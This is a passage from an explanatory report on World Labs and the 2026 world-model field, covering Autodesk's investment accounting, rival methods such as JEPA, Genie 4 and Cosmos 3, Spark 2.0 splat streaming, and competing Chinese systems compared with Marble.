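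The easier way to combine them is to start with the design file, because turning a design into a picture only requires discarding information, and nobody has to convert splats. The architect draws the office in Revit with a 900-millimetre door, exports a simple 3D model and imports it into Chisel, Marble's layout mode. She then describes the style she wants, and Marble generates a furnished office for the client to walk around. The door's exact width stays in Revit.

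Marble may not follow the layout exactly, so the door in the generated office might not look 900 millimetres wide. If the architect changes the door and generates the office again, the sofa may change too. Neither problem matters much in an early meeting with the client.

The other direction would be more valuable to Autodesk's main customers. An architect renovating an old office could photograph it, and a World Labs model could turn the photographs into a rough 3D scene. A neural CAD model could then propose walls, doors and constraints, which the architect would correct using measurements of the office. The idea fits Autodesk's plans, since GamesBeat lists images and existing geometry among the inputs that designers might one day use with neural CAD. But it would need a more accurate copy of the real room than Marble makes.

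Structural engineering is even further away. Whether a beam can hold up a floor depends on its material, thickness and connections to the columns, and most of that is hidden behind plaster. AEC Magazine saw a considerable gap between Marble's scenes and AI that could really help a structural engineer, and called the investment a long-term bet.

### The investment in Autodesk's accounts

Autodesk's filings suggest that it paid for the shares before it announced the deal. Its financial year ends on 31 January, and its cash flow statement has a line for strategic investments. The annual figures below come from edgar.tools, a site that compiles company filings, and the last figure is from Autodesk's July quarterly report.

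| Period | Spent on strategic investments |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $27 million |
| Year to January 2025 | $22 million |
| Year to January 2026 | $216 million |
| Six months to July 2026 | $10 million |

Autodesk's April *FORM 10-Q* (2026) reports spending of just $5 million for February to April, the quarter in which Anagnost announced the investment. Autodesk almost certainly paid the $200 million in the previous fiscal year, so World Labs had the money by the end of January, no more than nine days after Bloomberg reported the talks.

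Autodesk could afford the investment, which equaled about six weeks of its research and development spending at its rate in the first half of 2026, and a seventh of the $1.4 billion it had spent buying back its own shares in the previous financial year. On the results call, Anagnost briefly mentioned World Labs as an example of the partners Autodesk was gathering around its own AI.

The accounts do not show how the investment performed. Autodesk valued all its direct holdings in private companies at $346 million in January and $392 million in July. Over those six months, it raised the value of some holdings by $60 million and cut others by $15 million, but its table of these changes does not break them down by company. Under its accounting method, a private holding generally stays at its purchase price until the owner sees a new price for similar shares or decides that the holding has lost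 value. The $60 million may or may not include a gain on World Labs.

Autodesk's next results, published on 24 November, cover the three months to 31 October (Autodesk, 2026). AMD completed its purchase of World Labs in November, so the exchange of Autodesk's shares in World Labs falls in the following quarter.

### The collaboration after AMD's purchase

Autodesk had agreed to advise World Labs when it was an independent research company. In November, World Labs became part of AMD, and Li became AMD's chief scientist, reporting to Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Autodesk no longer owned part of World Labs, and it is unclear whether it remained an adviser after the sale. AMD would have some reason to continue the collaboration, since designers who work in 3D buy computers with powerful graphics chips.

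There is little evidence of joint work between Autodesk and World Labs. GamesBeat's summary of Haley's June paper credits more than 15 years of research at Autodesk and doesn't mention World Labs. World Labs uses Blender, a free competitor to Autodesk's Maya, as its example when it describes adding its newest model, Atlas, to existing creative software. The companies could still be collaborating on research, which could take years to reach a product.

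## Competing companies and the dispute over method

World Labs was one of several companies that raised large sums for world models in 2026, and its rivals disagreed about what such a model should predict. They barely agreed on what the term meant. Jiang (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says it has come to mean whatever current AI systems lack.

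The newsletter The Deep View lists the rounds of Luma, Runway and General Intuition. This table adds the two largest.

| Company | Date | Raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | November 2025 | $900 million | $4 billion |
| Runway | February 2026 | $315 million | $5.3 billion |
| World Labs | February 2026 | $1 billion | about $5 billion, unconfirmed |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the new money |
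| General Intuition | June 2026 | $320 million | $2.3 billion |

The four rounds of 2026 add up to about $2.7 billion, and World Labs and AMI Labs raised three quarters of it. Among smaller companies, The Information reported that PixVerse, a Chinese start-up with a real-time world model, was close to completing a $200 million round. Fortune (2026) reported that the investment firm Kindred Ventures backed both Overworld, which builds video game worlds, and Causal Labs, which predicts the weather. Olson (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within two weeks in April.

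Three rivals show how far the methods differ: AMI Labs, Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos.

### AMI Labs

LeCun started AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. The company was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company, which had no product, was valued at $4.53 billion including the new money, so the investors got about 23% of it.

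In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions, which is close to the strict definition. His method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If the training data includes a video of a robot arm pushing a cup, one round of training goes roughly like this:

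1. The training program takes a short clip, $x$, and the clip that follows it, $y$.
2. A network called an encoder turns $x$ into a list of numbers, $s_x$, known as a representation.
3. A second encoder turns $y$ into a list of its own, $s_y$.
4. A third network, the predictor $P$, gets $s_x$ and the arm's action $a$, and guesses $s_y$.
5. The program measures how far off the guess is, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink the error.

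The error is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$L = \|P(s_x, a) - s_y\|^2$$

A JEPA model is not trained to reproduce the clip, so its encoder can leave out the grain of the table and keep the position of the cup. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent also made its predictions in compressed form, but they had trained its first network to reproduce each frame from the compressed numbers.

But it can also leave out the cup. If both encoders output all zeros for every clip, the predictor only has to output zeros too, and the error is zero even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero error this way, because its output is compared with what the camera recorded.

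LeCun and other researchers have used two main remedies. The first makes the second encoder a slow copy of the first. After each round, its adjustable numbers $\bar\theta$ move a tiny step towards the first encoder's numbers $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$$

When $m$ is 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way. Training never adjusts the copy directly to make its output easier to predict. A list of zeros would still get a perfect score, but training usually doesn't end up there, for reasons that are only partly understood.

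The second remedy adds a penalty for representations that vary too little. For each position in the list, the program computes the standard deviation across a batch of clips and applies the penalty if it is below a threshold, such as 1. If the first number is 3 for all four clips in a batch, its standard deviation is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum. If the values are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and there is no penalty. Another penalty applies when two positions rise and fall together, because the encoder could otherwise copy one useful number into every position.

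To plan with such a model, a robot encodes a photograph of the goal, such as the cup on a shelf. It then runs many possible actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's.

AMI's mission statement, reproduced by Conffab, lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among its intended uses. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who runs AMI's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Because AMI has said it may take about five years to produce something to sell, it competed with World Labs for investors and researchers but hardly for customers.

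### Genie

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate video one frame at a time in response to what the user does. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced the first version that ran in real time, at 24 frames per second and 720p. Users could also type in events, such as a change in the weather. The public can try Genie through Project Genie, a Google Labs prototype in which the user describes an environment and a character, then walks, drives or flies through the result.

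Genie 4 followed in late October 2026. It was the first of Google's real-time world models to generate sound (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*), and at first only trusted testers could use it. Google opened it to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Google pays for the work itself, so there is no funding round to compare with World Labs'.

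The biggest change in method is that other models now help run the simulated world. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* explains that Gemini Omni anchors the simulation in how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models interpret prompts and plan what should happen. Huxiu's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) gives the example of a stove catching fire, after which smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should come on and people should react. A model that only continues the video may miss a step, so a language model directs the sequence of events.

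DeepMind has also tried this setup for robotics. Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. This could help with rehearsing a plan, but a caption such as "pick up the pipette" contains much less information than the commands that move a real arm. To test those commands, an engineer needs a model that accepts them.

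### Cosmos

Nvidia built Cosmos for that purpose. It released Cosmos 3 on 1 June 2026 after training it on 20 trillion tokens of data, including almost a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, and recordings of human and robot actions, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). Nvidia pays for Cosmos out of its own revenue and gives the models away, which makes sense because it sells the chips that run them.

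Cosmos 3 is one network that does several jobs, depending on its input. Given an image of a kitchen and a series of arm movements, it generates video of what should happen. Given a video, it infers the movements. Given an image and an instruction, it outputs the movements, so it is also a robot policy. World Labs' division into renderers, simulators and planners doesn't fit Cosmos 3 very well, since it is at least both a renderer and a planner.

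The difficulty is that a car, a human hand and a robot arm have very different controls. Nvidia's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes how the company reduces them to a common form. If $T_t$ is the pose of the hand at time $t$, the action is the change since the previous moment:

$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\,T_t$$

Nvidia stores an action as a change in position and rotation, so a hand that moves two centimetres forward produces the same action wherever it started. The change takes nine numbers, three for the movement and six for the rotation, and a gripper needs one more for how far open it is. The action of a car or a camera is just its movement. This shared format lets Nvidia train one model on recordings of hands, grippers, cars and cameras.

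A version of Cosmos 3 scored 39.7 on Nvidia's robot-control test, compared with 28.1 for π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence. Nvidia's policy also ranked first on RoboArena when the company wrote its report.

On 5 November Nvidia released more Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation (Joshi (2026), in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*). The four models have 16 billion parameters each, and two of them take opposite approaches to physics, as the developer O'Shei (2026) explains in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*. Sim-Bimanual predicts video directly from a robot's controls, which consist of 59 joint values. Sim-Transfer uses an ordinary simulator to work out the contacts and distances, and the network only turns the result into realistic camera images.

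The table compares the three rivals with Marble, World Labs' main product.

| | Marble | AMI Labs' approach | Genie 4 | Cosmos 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | A 3D scene | Abstract representations | Video frames and sound | Video, images, sound, text and actions |
| Actions as input | No, the user moves through a finished scene | Yes, when used for planning | Yes, movement controls and typed instructions | Yes, movements of a camera, vehicle, hand or robot |
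| How it remembers the scene | A saved file | Lists of numbers | Earlier frames | Earlier frames in its context |
| What users can export | Splats, meshes, panoramas and video | No pictures or 3D files | Video at most, since it builds no 3D model | Video and robot actions |
| Who can use it | Anyone, with exports on paid plans | No product on sale | Trusted testers and eligible AI Ultra subscribers | Anyone with suitable hardware, because the weights are open |

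### Is it wasteful to generate pixels?

LeCun objects that most of what Genie and Cosmos generate is impossible to predict and doesn't matter. If a robot is in a kitchen with a tree outside the window, for example, no model can predict where each leaf will be in two seconds, and the robot doesn't need it to. A video generator has to draw the leaves anyway, while a JEPA can leave them out and is rewarded in training for doing so. The encoder collapses when it takes this too far and leaves out everything.

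A model outputs about 22 million pixels a second at Genie 3's resolution and frame rate, while six numbers are enough to specify a cup's position and orientation. AMI's Pascale Fung argued at the ICML conference in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

The objection is weaker against current models than the pixel count suggests. A diffusion model picks one plausible arrangement of the leaves, so it doesn't have to predict the true position of each one. Most video generators also work on compressed video rather than raw pixels. Cosmos 3 uses one token for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, or 4,096 pixels, which reduces the 22 million pixels to about 5,400 tokens. LeCun could fairly reply that those tokens must still hold enough detail to redraw the leaves.

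The best evidence for LeCun's side comes from Meta, which released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while he was still there. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and move objects with robot arms in two labs where they had collected no training data. In a comparison with an early Cosmos model, choosing each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with Cosmos, which had to generate video for every candidate action.

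That is a big difference in speed, though 16 seconds is still slow for a robot. Cosmos has also changed a lot since then. Cosmos 3 can output actions directly, without generating and comparing many possible videos. Its score against π0.5 suggests that learning to generate video prepares a model well to control a robot, which would be surprising if predicting pixels were mostly wasted effort.

LeCun also argues that large language models are a dead end, as he did at a conference in July (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). This looks harder to defend given how well GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid. But JEPA could still be the most efficient way to train a robot's planner, even if language models keep improving.

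For World Labs' customers, the argument hardly matters. A film-maker needs to see the leaves.

### Will larger models become consistent?

People who generate worlds frame by frame expect consistency to come from scale, without a built-in 3D scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency "an emergent capability" and argue that its worlds are richer and more dynamic than those made with splats or NeRFs because the model creates each frame anew.

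Genie 2's worlds lasted up to a minute in late 2024. Eight months later, Genie 3's worlds stayed mostly consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory went back up to a minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second.

Progress from Genie 3 to Genie 4 was less encouraging on this point. Realism, sound and control all improved, but Google DeepMind still gives the limit as "a few minutes of continuous interaction", almost the same words it used for Genie 3 fourteen months earlier. Huxiu, citing The Verge, puts the limit at two minutes, twice that of the Genie 3 version of Project Genie. DeepMind warns that details and objects can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around, which is the main thing people do in these worlds.

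The cost of computing power may explain part of the time limit, since each extra minute uses more of it. Greater scale may still overcome the rest. But Genie 4 doesn't test scale alone, because DeepMind also gave it a language model to keep events coherent.

Small errors also add up. If a model moves a robot's hand an extra 0.2 millimetres to the left in each frame, after ten seconds at 24 frames per second the hand is almost 5 centimetres off and would miss the cup. Nvidia tries to prevent this by training its interactive models partly on their own earlier output, so that they learn to recover from their mistakes. O'Shei still considers it far more reliable to let a physics engine keep track of where things are.

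### The case for storing the scene

A saved 3D scene doesn't drift, no matter how long the visitor spends upstairs. Nobody could run a long version of that test on Genie 4, because the session would end first.

A stored scene also lets software calculate the distance between two points on a mesh. In a generated video, software has to estimate the distance from the picture, and the estimate may change from one frame to the next. This is an advantage of the format more than of Marble, whose scale is only approximate. DeepMind says Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and World Labs doesn't promise such accuracy for Marble either.

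Marble's clearest advantage is cost. If a thousand people each explore a kitchen for an hour, the studio pays about $1.26 once to generate the kitchen with Marble, and the visitors' own devices draw it. With a frame-by-frame model that needs one data-centre chip per visitor, at an assumed $3 an hour, the same visits cost $3,000. Chips will get cheaper and one chip may eventually serve several people, but the cost will still grow with the number of visitors.

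On the other hand, Genie 4 can set fire to the stove, while the Marble kitchen is static.

World Labs, too, has avoided committing to one method, first with RTFM and then with Atlas, which can output both frames and explicit 3D. The company reports that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue, so it shares some of DeepMind's confidence in scaling.

### Do realistic worlds behave realistically?

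A model can make good predictions and still represent the place it describes inaccurately. Jiang mentions a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to plan a detour.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested models that generate driving video for a similar weakness, by connecting them to a driving program trained on real data. In the first test, the program watched generated video and chose where to steer, but its choices had no effect on the car. Scores for safety, progress and comfort were between 71% and 79%.

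In the second test, the program actually steered the car. If it drifted left, the world model had to generate the view from further left, and the program had to react to that view. The cars now completed only 7% to 14% of their routes before they crashed, left the road or ran out of time. The best model managed 13.5%, which would be 135 metres of a one-kilometre route.

This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that looking right and behaving right are different. But the main results don't include a score for the same driving program in a world with no errors, so the program itself may have caused some of the crashes. Liang and colleagues tested research models from 2023 to 2025, which did not include Genie, Cosmos or Marble.

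Ten people also rated the videos, giving them average scores of 2 to 3 out of 10. They found the videos from a model called OpenDWM the most realistic. But when software trained to find cars and pedestrians in real footage was applied to the generated videos, OpenDWM scored 22% and DiST-4D scored 33%. DiST-4D, which generates the distance to everything in the picture along with its colour, also produced the best images from new viewpoints when the researchers turned the videos into moving splats.

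Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should make geometry a central goal. That supports Li's side of the argument, with two reservations. DiST-4D also had real frames to work from, which some competing models lacked, so depth may not account for all of its advantage. And a model can learn depth, as DiST-4D does, without storing a scene as splats or a mesh.

Nvidia's Sim-Transfer goes further towards explicit 3D, since it relies on a physics engine.

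## Marble after the round and the open models measured against it

On 3 March 2026, two weeks after the round, World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) argued for explicit 3D by comparing it to programming. To sort a million numbers, it makes more sense to have a language model write a sorting program than write out the sorted list, because people can read, test, store and rerun a program. World Labs argues that a model that generates a world frame by frame is like a language model writing out the list, because nobody can open its world, fix one wall and pass the result to other software. Such a model also takes kicking a ball and deleting a wall as the same kind of input, although the first happens inside the world and the second changes its design. A model that outputs a 3D scene produces a file that people can edit and that a game or physics engine can run, much as a processor runs code.

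The analogy to source code is a bit generous to Marble. Source code is easy to change because its parts have names and purposes, which Marble's splats lack. A Marble scene is more like a compiled program, which a computer can run but people struggle to edit. The essay also calls frame-by-frame generation a "compelling research direction" and includes RTFM, the company's own frame model, in its plans.

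### Marble 1.1 and 1.1 Plus

World Labs released Marble's first new models since the launch on 2 April, according to its release notes, and announced them five days later in a post that Li (2026) shared. According to the post, Marble 1.1 improves lighting and contrast and greatly reduces visual artifacts. It costs 1,500 credits per world, the same as the original model, and World Labs recommends it to new users. The company gave no measurements of the improvement, but it kept Marble 1.0 available, so customers could run the same picture through both.

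Marble 1.1 Plus makes larger worlds. According to Rubloff's *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus*, earlier models filled a fixed amount of space, and users who wanted more had to enlarge the world afterwards. The new model extends a scene automatically where it can. It adds up to five "dynamic cubes" of space at 300 credits each, on top of the basic 1,500 credits, according to World Labs' *Choosing a model*.

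The largest world therefore costs 3,000 credits, or $3 on the cheapest paid plan. A basic world with one manual enlargement costs 3,500 credits. World Labs doesn't give the size of a cube in that guide, so it is hard to tell how much floor area a customer gets for the money.

### Why a browser can't download 100 million splats

Larger worlds need more splats, and the visitor's device has to draw them. World Labs' *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web* (14 April 2026) describes Spark 2.0, a new version of the company's free library for showing splats on the web. Spark 2.0 can handle scenes of 100 million splats or more, about 50 times as many as a full Marble world had at launch.

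Download size is the most obvious problem. Ten million splats take up to 2.3 gigabytes in PLY, the original, uncompressed splat format, and 200 to 250 megabytes in SPZ, a compressed format. A scene of 100 million splats needs ten times as much.

The figures in this table are for a connection of 50 megabits a second. Those in the last two rows also depend on the assumption that Spark's own format compresses about as well as SPZ, which would make each chunk of 65,536 splats about 1.5 megabytes.

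| What the browser downloads | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, PLY | up to 23 GB | about 1 hour |
| Whole scene, SPZ | 2 to 2.5 GB | 5 to 7 minutes |
| 40 chunks, enough for one detailed view | about 60 MB | about 10 seconds |
| First chunk, a rough version of the whole scene | about 1.5 MB | a quarter of a second |

With SPZ, the browser also can't draw any splats until the whole file has arrived, because the format stores the positions of all the splats, then all their opacities, and so on. Storing similar numbers together makes the file compress better.

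Memory is the next limit. Spark's *New Features in 2.0* gives the compact format's size as 16 bytes per splat, so 100 million splats would take 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory. Phone browsers cap how much memory a page can use. By default, Spark reserves space for 16 million splats, which takes 256 megabytes. A more precise format, for scenes so large that rounding errors become visible, doubles the memory needed.

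Even a device with enough memory couldn't draw the full scene fast enough. Most consumer devices can draw between 1 and 5 million splats at interactive speeds, according to World Labs. Spark's default limit is 500,000 to 2.5 million per frame, depending on the device. At the upper limit, Spark draws one splat for every 40 in the scene.

### Choosing which splats to draw

Spark chooses splats with a level-of-detail tree. The original splats are at the bottom. Each larger splat above them approximates the shape and colour of a few smaller ones, and a single splat at the top stands for the whole object. A distant bookcase might need only a few large splats, while one next to the camera needs the originals.

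For each view, the program works down from the top:

1. It calculates how large the top splat would look on the screen and puts it in a queue.
2. It takes the largest splat out of the queue.
3. If that splat is smaller than a pixel or is one of the originals, the program marks it for drawing.
4. Otherwise it replaces the splat with the smaller ones below it, and adds those to the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the next replacement would exceed the limit, then draws everything it has.

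Suppose the limit is three splats and the top one would be 900 pixels wide. The program replaces it with a 600-pixel splat for the near wall and a 200-pixel splat for the far wall. The near wall's splat is wider, so the program splits it into two, 350 and 300 pixels wide. It then stops, because another split would make four splats.

Spark can also treat splats away from the centre of the view as smaller than they are, so it splits them less often and keeps most of the detail where the visitor is looking.

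Spark replaces individual splats as the visitor approaches an object. This avoids most of the jumps that visitors would see in a simpler system, which would store a few complete versions of each object and switch between them.

World Labs offers two ways to build the tree. One, Tiny-LoD, divides the scene into a grid of cubes, merges the splats in each cube, and repeats this with larger cubes until one splat remains. It takes 1 to 3 seconds for a million splats, so a web page can run it while loading.

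Bhatt-LoD is slower but gives better results. It starts with the smallest splats and merges them in pairs, choosing partners with similar shapes and colours. To compare shapes it uses the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how much two distributions overlap. For two round splats of the same width $\sigma$ whose centres are $d$ apart, the distance is:

$$D = \frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

If the centres are one width apart, $D$ is 0.125 and the splats are good candidates for merging. At four widths, $D$ is 2 and merging them would smear detail across the gap.

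### Streaming the rest

World Labs designed a file format for the tree, called RAD. RAD divides the tree into chunks of 65,536 splats. The start of the file lists where each chunk is, so the browser can request chunks in any order. Within each chunk, RAD groups similar numbers together, as SPZ does.

The first chunk contains the largest splats in the tree, so visitors see a blurry version of the whole scene almost at once. Each later chunk covers one region. As Spark works down the tree, it visits the splats that look largest first and lists the chunks it needs, and the browser fetches them in that order. Until a chunk arrives, Spark draws the larger splat that its contents will replace.

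The graphics memory holds 256 chunks. When it is full, Spark discards chunks that the current view no longer needs. A visitor who turns round quickly may therefore see a blurry wall for a moment.

James C. Kane, who made *The Shadow of the Czar*, used Spark 2.0 for *Starspeed*, a multiplayer spaceship game with more than 100 million splats. Fujiwara Ryo of the Japanese company HoloLab used Spark 2.0 to display captured places on smartphones, with up to 40 million splats each. In June, World Labs presented ICARE, a browser-based world whose characters include historical figures such as Leonardo da Vinci.

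Spark makes huge scenes viewable but does not create them. Generating 100 million splats would take about 50 Marble worlds, which would cost about $63 through the API at mid-2026 prices. Joining the worlds would take a lot of work.

### HY-World 2.0

Two days after the Spark post, Tencent published a detailed account of a system that does much the same job as Marble. Tencent Hunyuan's *HY-World 2.0* (2026) describes how it turns text or a single picture into a scene made of splats, and how it reconstructs places from several pictures or a video. From a single picture, the process has five steps:

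1. **Panorama (15 seconds).** A diffusion model extends the picture to cover every direction. It learned from examples how a picture fits into a panorama, so it doesn't need to know the camera's focal length.
2. **Camera paths (182 seconds).** The system estimates the distance to everything in the panorama and works out where a person could walk. It then plans up to 35 paths, including some that circle large objects and some that look into gaps.
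3. **New views (286 seconds).** A video diffusion model generates pictures along those paths.
4. **Depth (102 seconds).** Another network estimates the depth of the new pictures, and the system lines them all up in one point cloud.
5. **Splats (127 seconds).** The system fits splats to the panorama and the new pictures, and extracts a mesh for collisions.

The total is 712 seconds, or almost 12 minutes, though Tencent puts it at 10 in the text. The team split the work between several Nvidia H20 data-centre chips. Marble takes about five minutes.

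Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because pictures from different paths have to agree. For each new camera position, the model gets a rough image of the point cloud and the earlier pictures whose fields of view overlap most with the new view. RTFM retrieves frames in a similar way.

The model also generates separate still images instead of continuous video. Video models usually compress several frames together, which damages detail when the camera moves fast.

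In Tencent's tests, splats fitted to the panorama alone left large holes. Adding views from paths around the objects filled in the sides and backs of a car and a cabin. Marble also starts from a panorama, so it must have some way to fill such holes.

In another test, the system reduced the file size by removing splats that contributed little. Averaged over 10 scenes, PSNR, the image error score, was 25.18 with the original 6 million splats and 25.02 with the remaining 1.38 million.

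### Tencent's comparison with Marble

The comparison with Marble is much less thorough than the rest of Tencent's report. Tencent's team gave both systems the same panoramas in one test and the same ordinary pictures in another, then printed views of the results side by side. The team chose the examples itself and judged the results by eye. It didn't say how many scenes it had tried, and it reported no scores or outside judges.

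They concluded that Marble often departed from the input picture, and that it blurred or lost parts of things such as fences, cars and furniture when the camera moved far from the starting point. This is plausible, since World Labs itself warned that quality drops with distance from the centre. But the report's abstract claims only that the results are "comparable" to Marble's.

Tencent tested Marble 1.0 as it stood on 30 March, three days before the date World Labs gives for Marble 1.1. The main advertised improvement in 1.1 was fewer visual artifacts, so the comparison may already have been out of date when Tencent published it.

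Tencent measured HY-World's view generator against four other research systems on scenes whose real shape was known from many photographs, and HY-World's had the best overall score. But when it worked from one photograph on the Tanks and Temples scenes, only 44% of the points it generated were close to a real surface, and those points covered 41% of the real scene. A test like this would have been a better way to compare HY-World with Marble, since Marble can export geometry, but World Labs' terms forbid customers from benchmarking Marble.

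Tencent released the system in stages. *HY-World 2.0* (2026), the project's download page, dates the panorama model to 11 May and the code for generating whole worlds to 18 May. From then on, anyone with suitable chips could run the system and compare their results with Tencent's pictures.

### An open alternative to RTFM

InSpatio's WorldFM, released in March, competes with RTFM more than with Marble. InSpatio cites RTFM as its starting point and complains that World Labs gave few technical details and did not publish the code.

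WorldFM generates each frame separately. Before the user enters the scene, other models build a rough point cloud from the input picture and produce reference views. For every new camera position, WorldFM takes one reference view and an image of the point cloud from that position, and generates the frame in two denoising steps. Errors don't build up from frame to frame as they can in a video model, because every frame is based on the same fixed point cloud and reference views.

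Each frame is produced without reference to the one before it, so the picture visibly jitters as the user moves. Users also can't go beyond the area that the point cloud and reference views cover.

WorldFM produces about 25 frames a second at 512 by 512 pixels on one Nvidia H-series data-centre chip, and 10 on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The resolution is low, but running on a home computer at all is an achievement, since RTFM's demo needed an H100 five months earlier. InSpatio's only evidence for consistency is its own sample images, and it does not compare WorldFM with RTFM or Marble.

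### ABot-3DWorld 0

A third Chinese team, from Alibaba's mapping service Amap, followed in July. Amap wants to attach 3D scenes to restaurants and landmarks on its maps. AMAP CV Lab's *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) describes a system that, like HY-World, starts from a panorama and a point cloud and ends with splats. In between, it generates panoramic video. Each frame shows every direction, so the system needs fewer frames to cover the whole room, but each part of a frame is less sharp. Another model repairs the detail while the system fits the splats.

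With four RTX 4090 cards, generating the video takes about 12 minutes and making the splats about 10.

Amap scored its system against HY-World 2.0 using software that rates images. These are the averages over all its test scenes:

| | ABot-3DWorld 0 | HY-World 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality (Q-Align) | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Image quality (CLIP-IQA+) | 0.547 | 0.535 |
| Attractiveness (Laion-Aes) | 5.49 | 5.31 |
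| Similarity to the input (CLIP-I) | 0.917 | 0.911 |

The two are close, and none of these scores measures whether a wall is in the right place. Amap's team also ran Marble but published pictures of its results and no scores.

ABot-3DWorld 0's most interesting criticism of Marble concerns worlds made from several photographs or a video of a real place. It reports that Marble seemed to discard much of what the photographs showed and invent replacements. Its own system works out where each photograph was taken, reconstructs what it can, and then generates only the missing parts. The comparison shows a single scene, again judged by a competitor, but the criticism fits World Labs' own promise of only "elements" of the real space in such a world.

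According to the same report, Marble "dominates indoor scenes" but covers cities poorly. The passage is about which kinds of scene each system can handle, so the remark may refer to Marble's range more than its quality. If it refers to quality, it is stronger evidence than the side-by-side pictures, because Amap had no reason to flatter a rival.

### How large was World Labs' lead?

By mid-2026, World Labs' lead in generating static scenes was probably small. Five months after Marble's public launch, Tencent published a system with similar inputs and outputs, considered the results comparable, and then released the code for free. Marble 1.1 may have put World Labs ahead again, but Tencent tested the older version and Amap didn't say which one it used. Both teams treated Marble as the commercial product to beat, which suggests it was still the best or close to it, at least for rooms.

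Marble has clearer advantages as a service, since it is faster, includes an editor, and doesn't require customers to have their own graphics cards. Its price is less of an advantage. The two main stages of ABot-3DWorld 0 use about an hour and a half of one graphics card's time, so they cost less than a $1.26 Marble world if a card rents for under about 86 cents an hour.

Spark doesn't give World Labs much protection either, because a studio could generate its scenes with HY-World and stream them with Spark. *World Labs Releases Spark V2.0* notes that the software is open source under the permissive MIT licence, and it can convert any splat file.

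## SceniX and training robots in simulation, July 2026

World Labs had named robotics as one use for the $1 billion. On 21 July 2026, it bought SceniX, a start-up that copies real robot tasks into simulation. World Labs (2026) did not disclose the price in its announcement, so it is unclear how much of the $1 billion it spent on the purchase.

SceniX had three founders. Yunzhu Li, an assistant professor at Columbia University, had done postdoctoral research with Fei-Fei Li at Stanford. Changxi Zheng, another Columbia professor, specialises in simulation and had worked at Tencent and the visual effects studio Weta Digital. Sonny Hu had led engineering teams and worked on computer vision at Amazon.

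Despite the Stanford connection, SceniX first came to World Labs as a customer. It signed up for Marble in late 2025, and Fei-Fei Li didn't know whose account it was until she called Yunzhu Li, according to the interview transcript in 钛媒体's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*. Fei-Fei Li said SceniX brought experience with whole robot systems, from models to hardware, which World Labs lacked. World Labs had the generative models and 3D reconstruction that SceniX needed.

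Marble had already supplied backgrounds for robot simulations in Nvidia's Isaac Sim. In a project with Lightwheel, World Labs added Lightwheel's ready-made objects for the robot to handle. SceniX's method also copies how the particular objects in a task behave.

### From a real task to a simulation and back

World Labs calls the method real-to-sim-to-real, and described it a week after the purchase in World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). For a robot that plugs in cables, it works roughly like this:

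1. The team records the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the cables and some demonstrations of the task.
2. It rebuilds all of this as an interactive simulation, in which the cable should bend and slide as the real one does.
3. It plays the same list of arm movements in the simulation and on the real robot, and compares the camera images, the motion of the cable and the outcome.
4. It varies the simulation, changing the position of the objects, the clutter, the lighting, the physical properties and the camera's viewpoint.
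5. It trains a robot policy (the network that turns what a robot senses into its next action) in thousands of these variations.
6. It looks for conditions in which the policy fails, and generates more practice there.
7. It runs the policy on the real robot.

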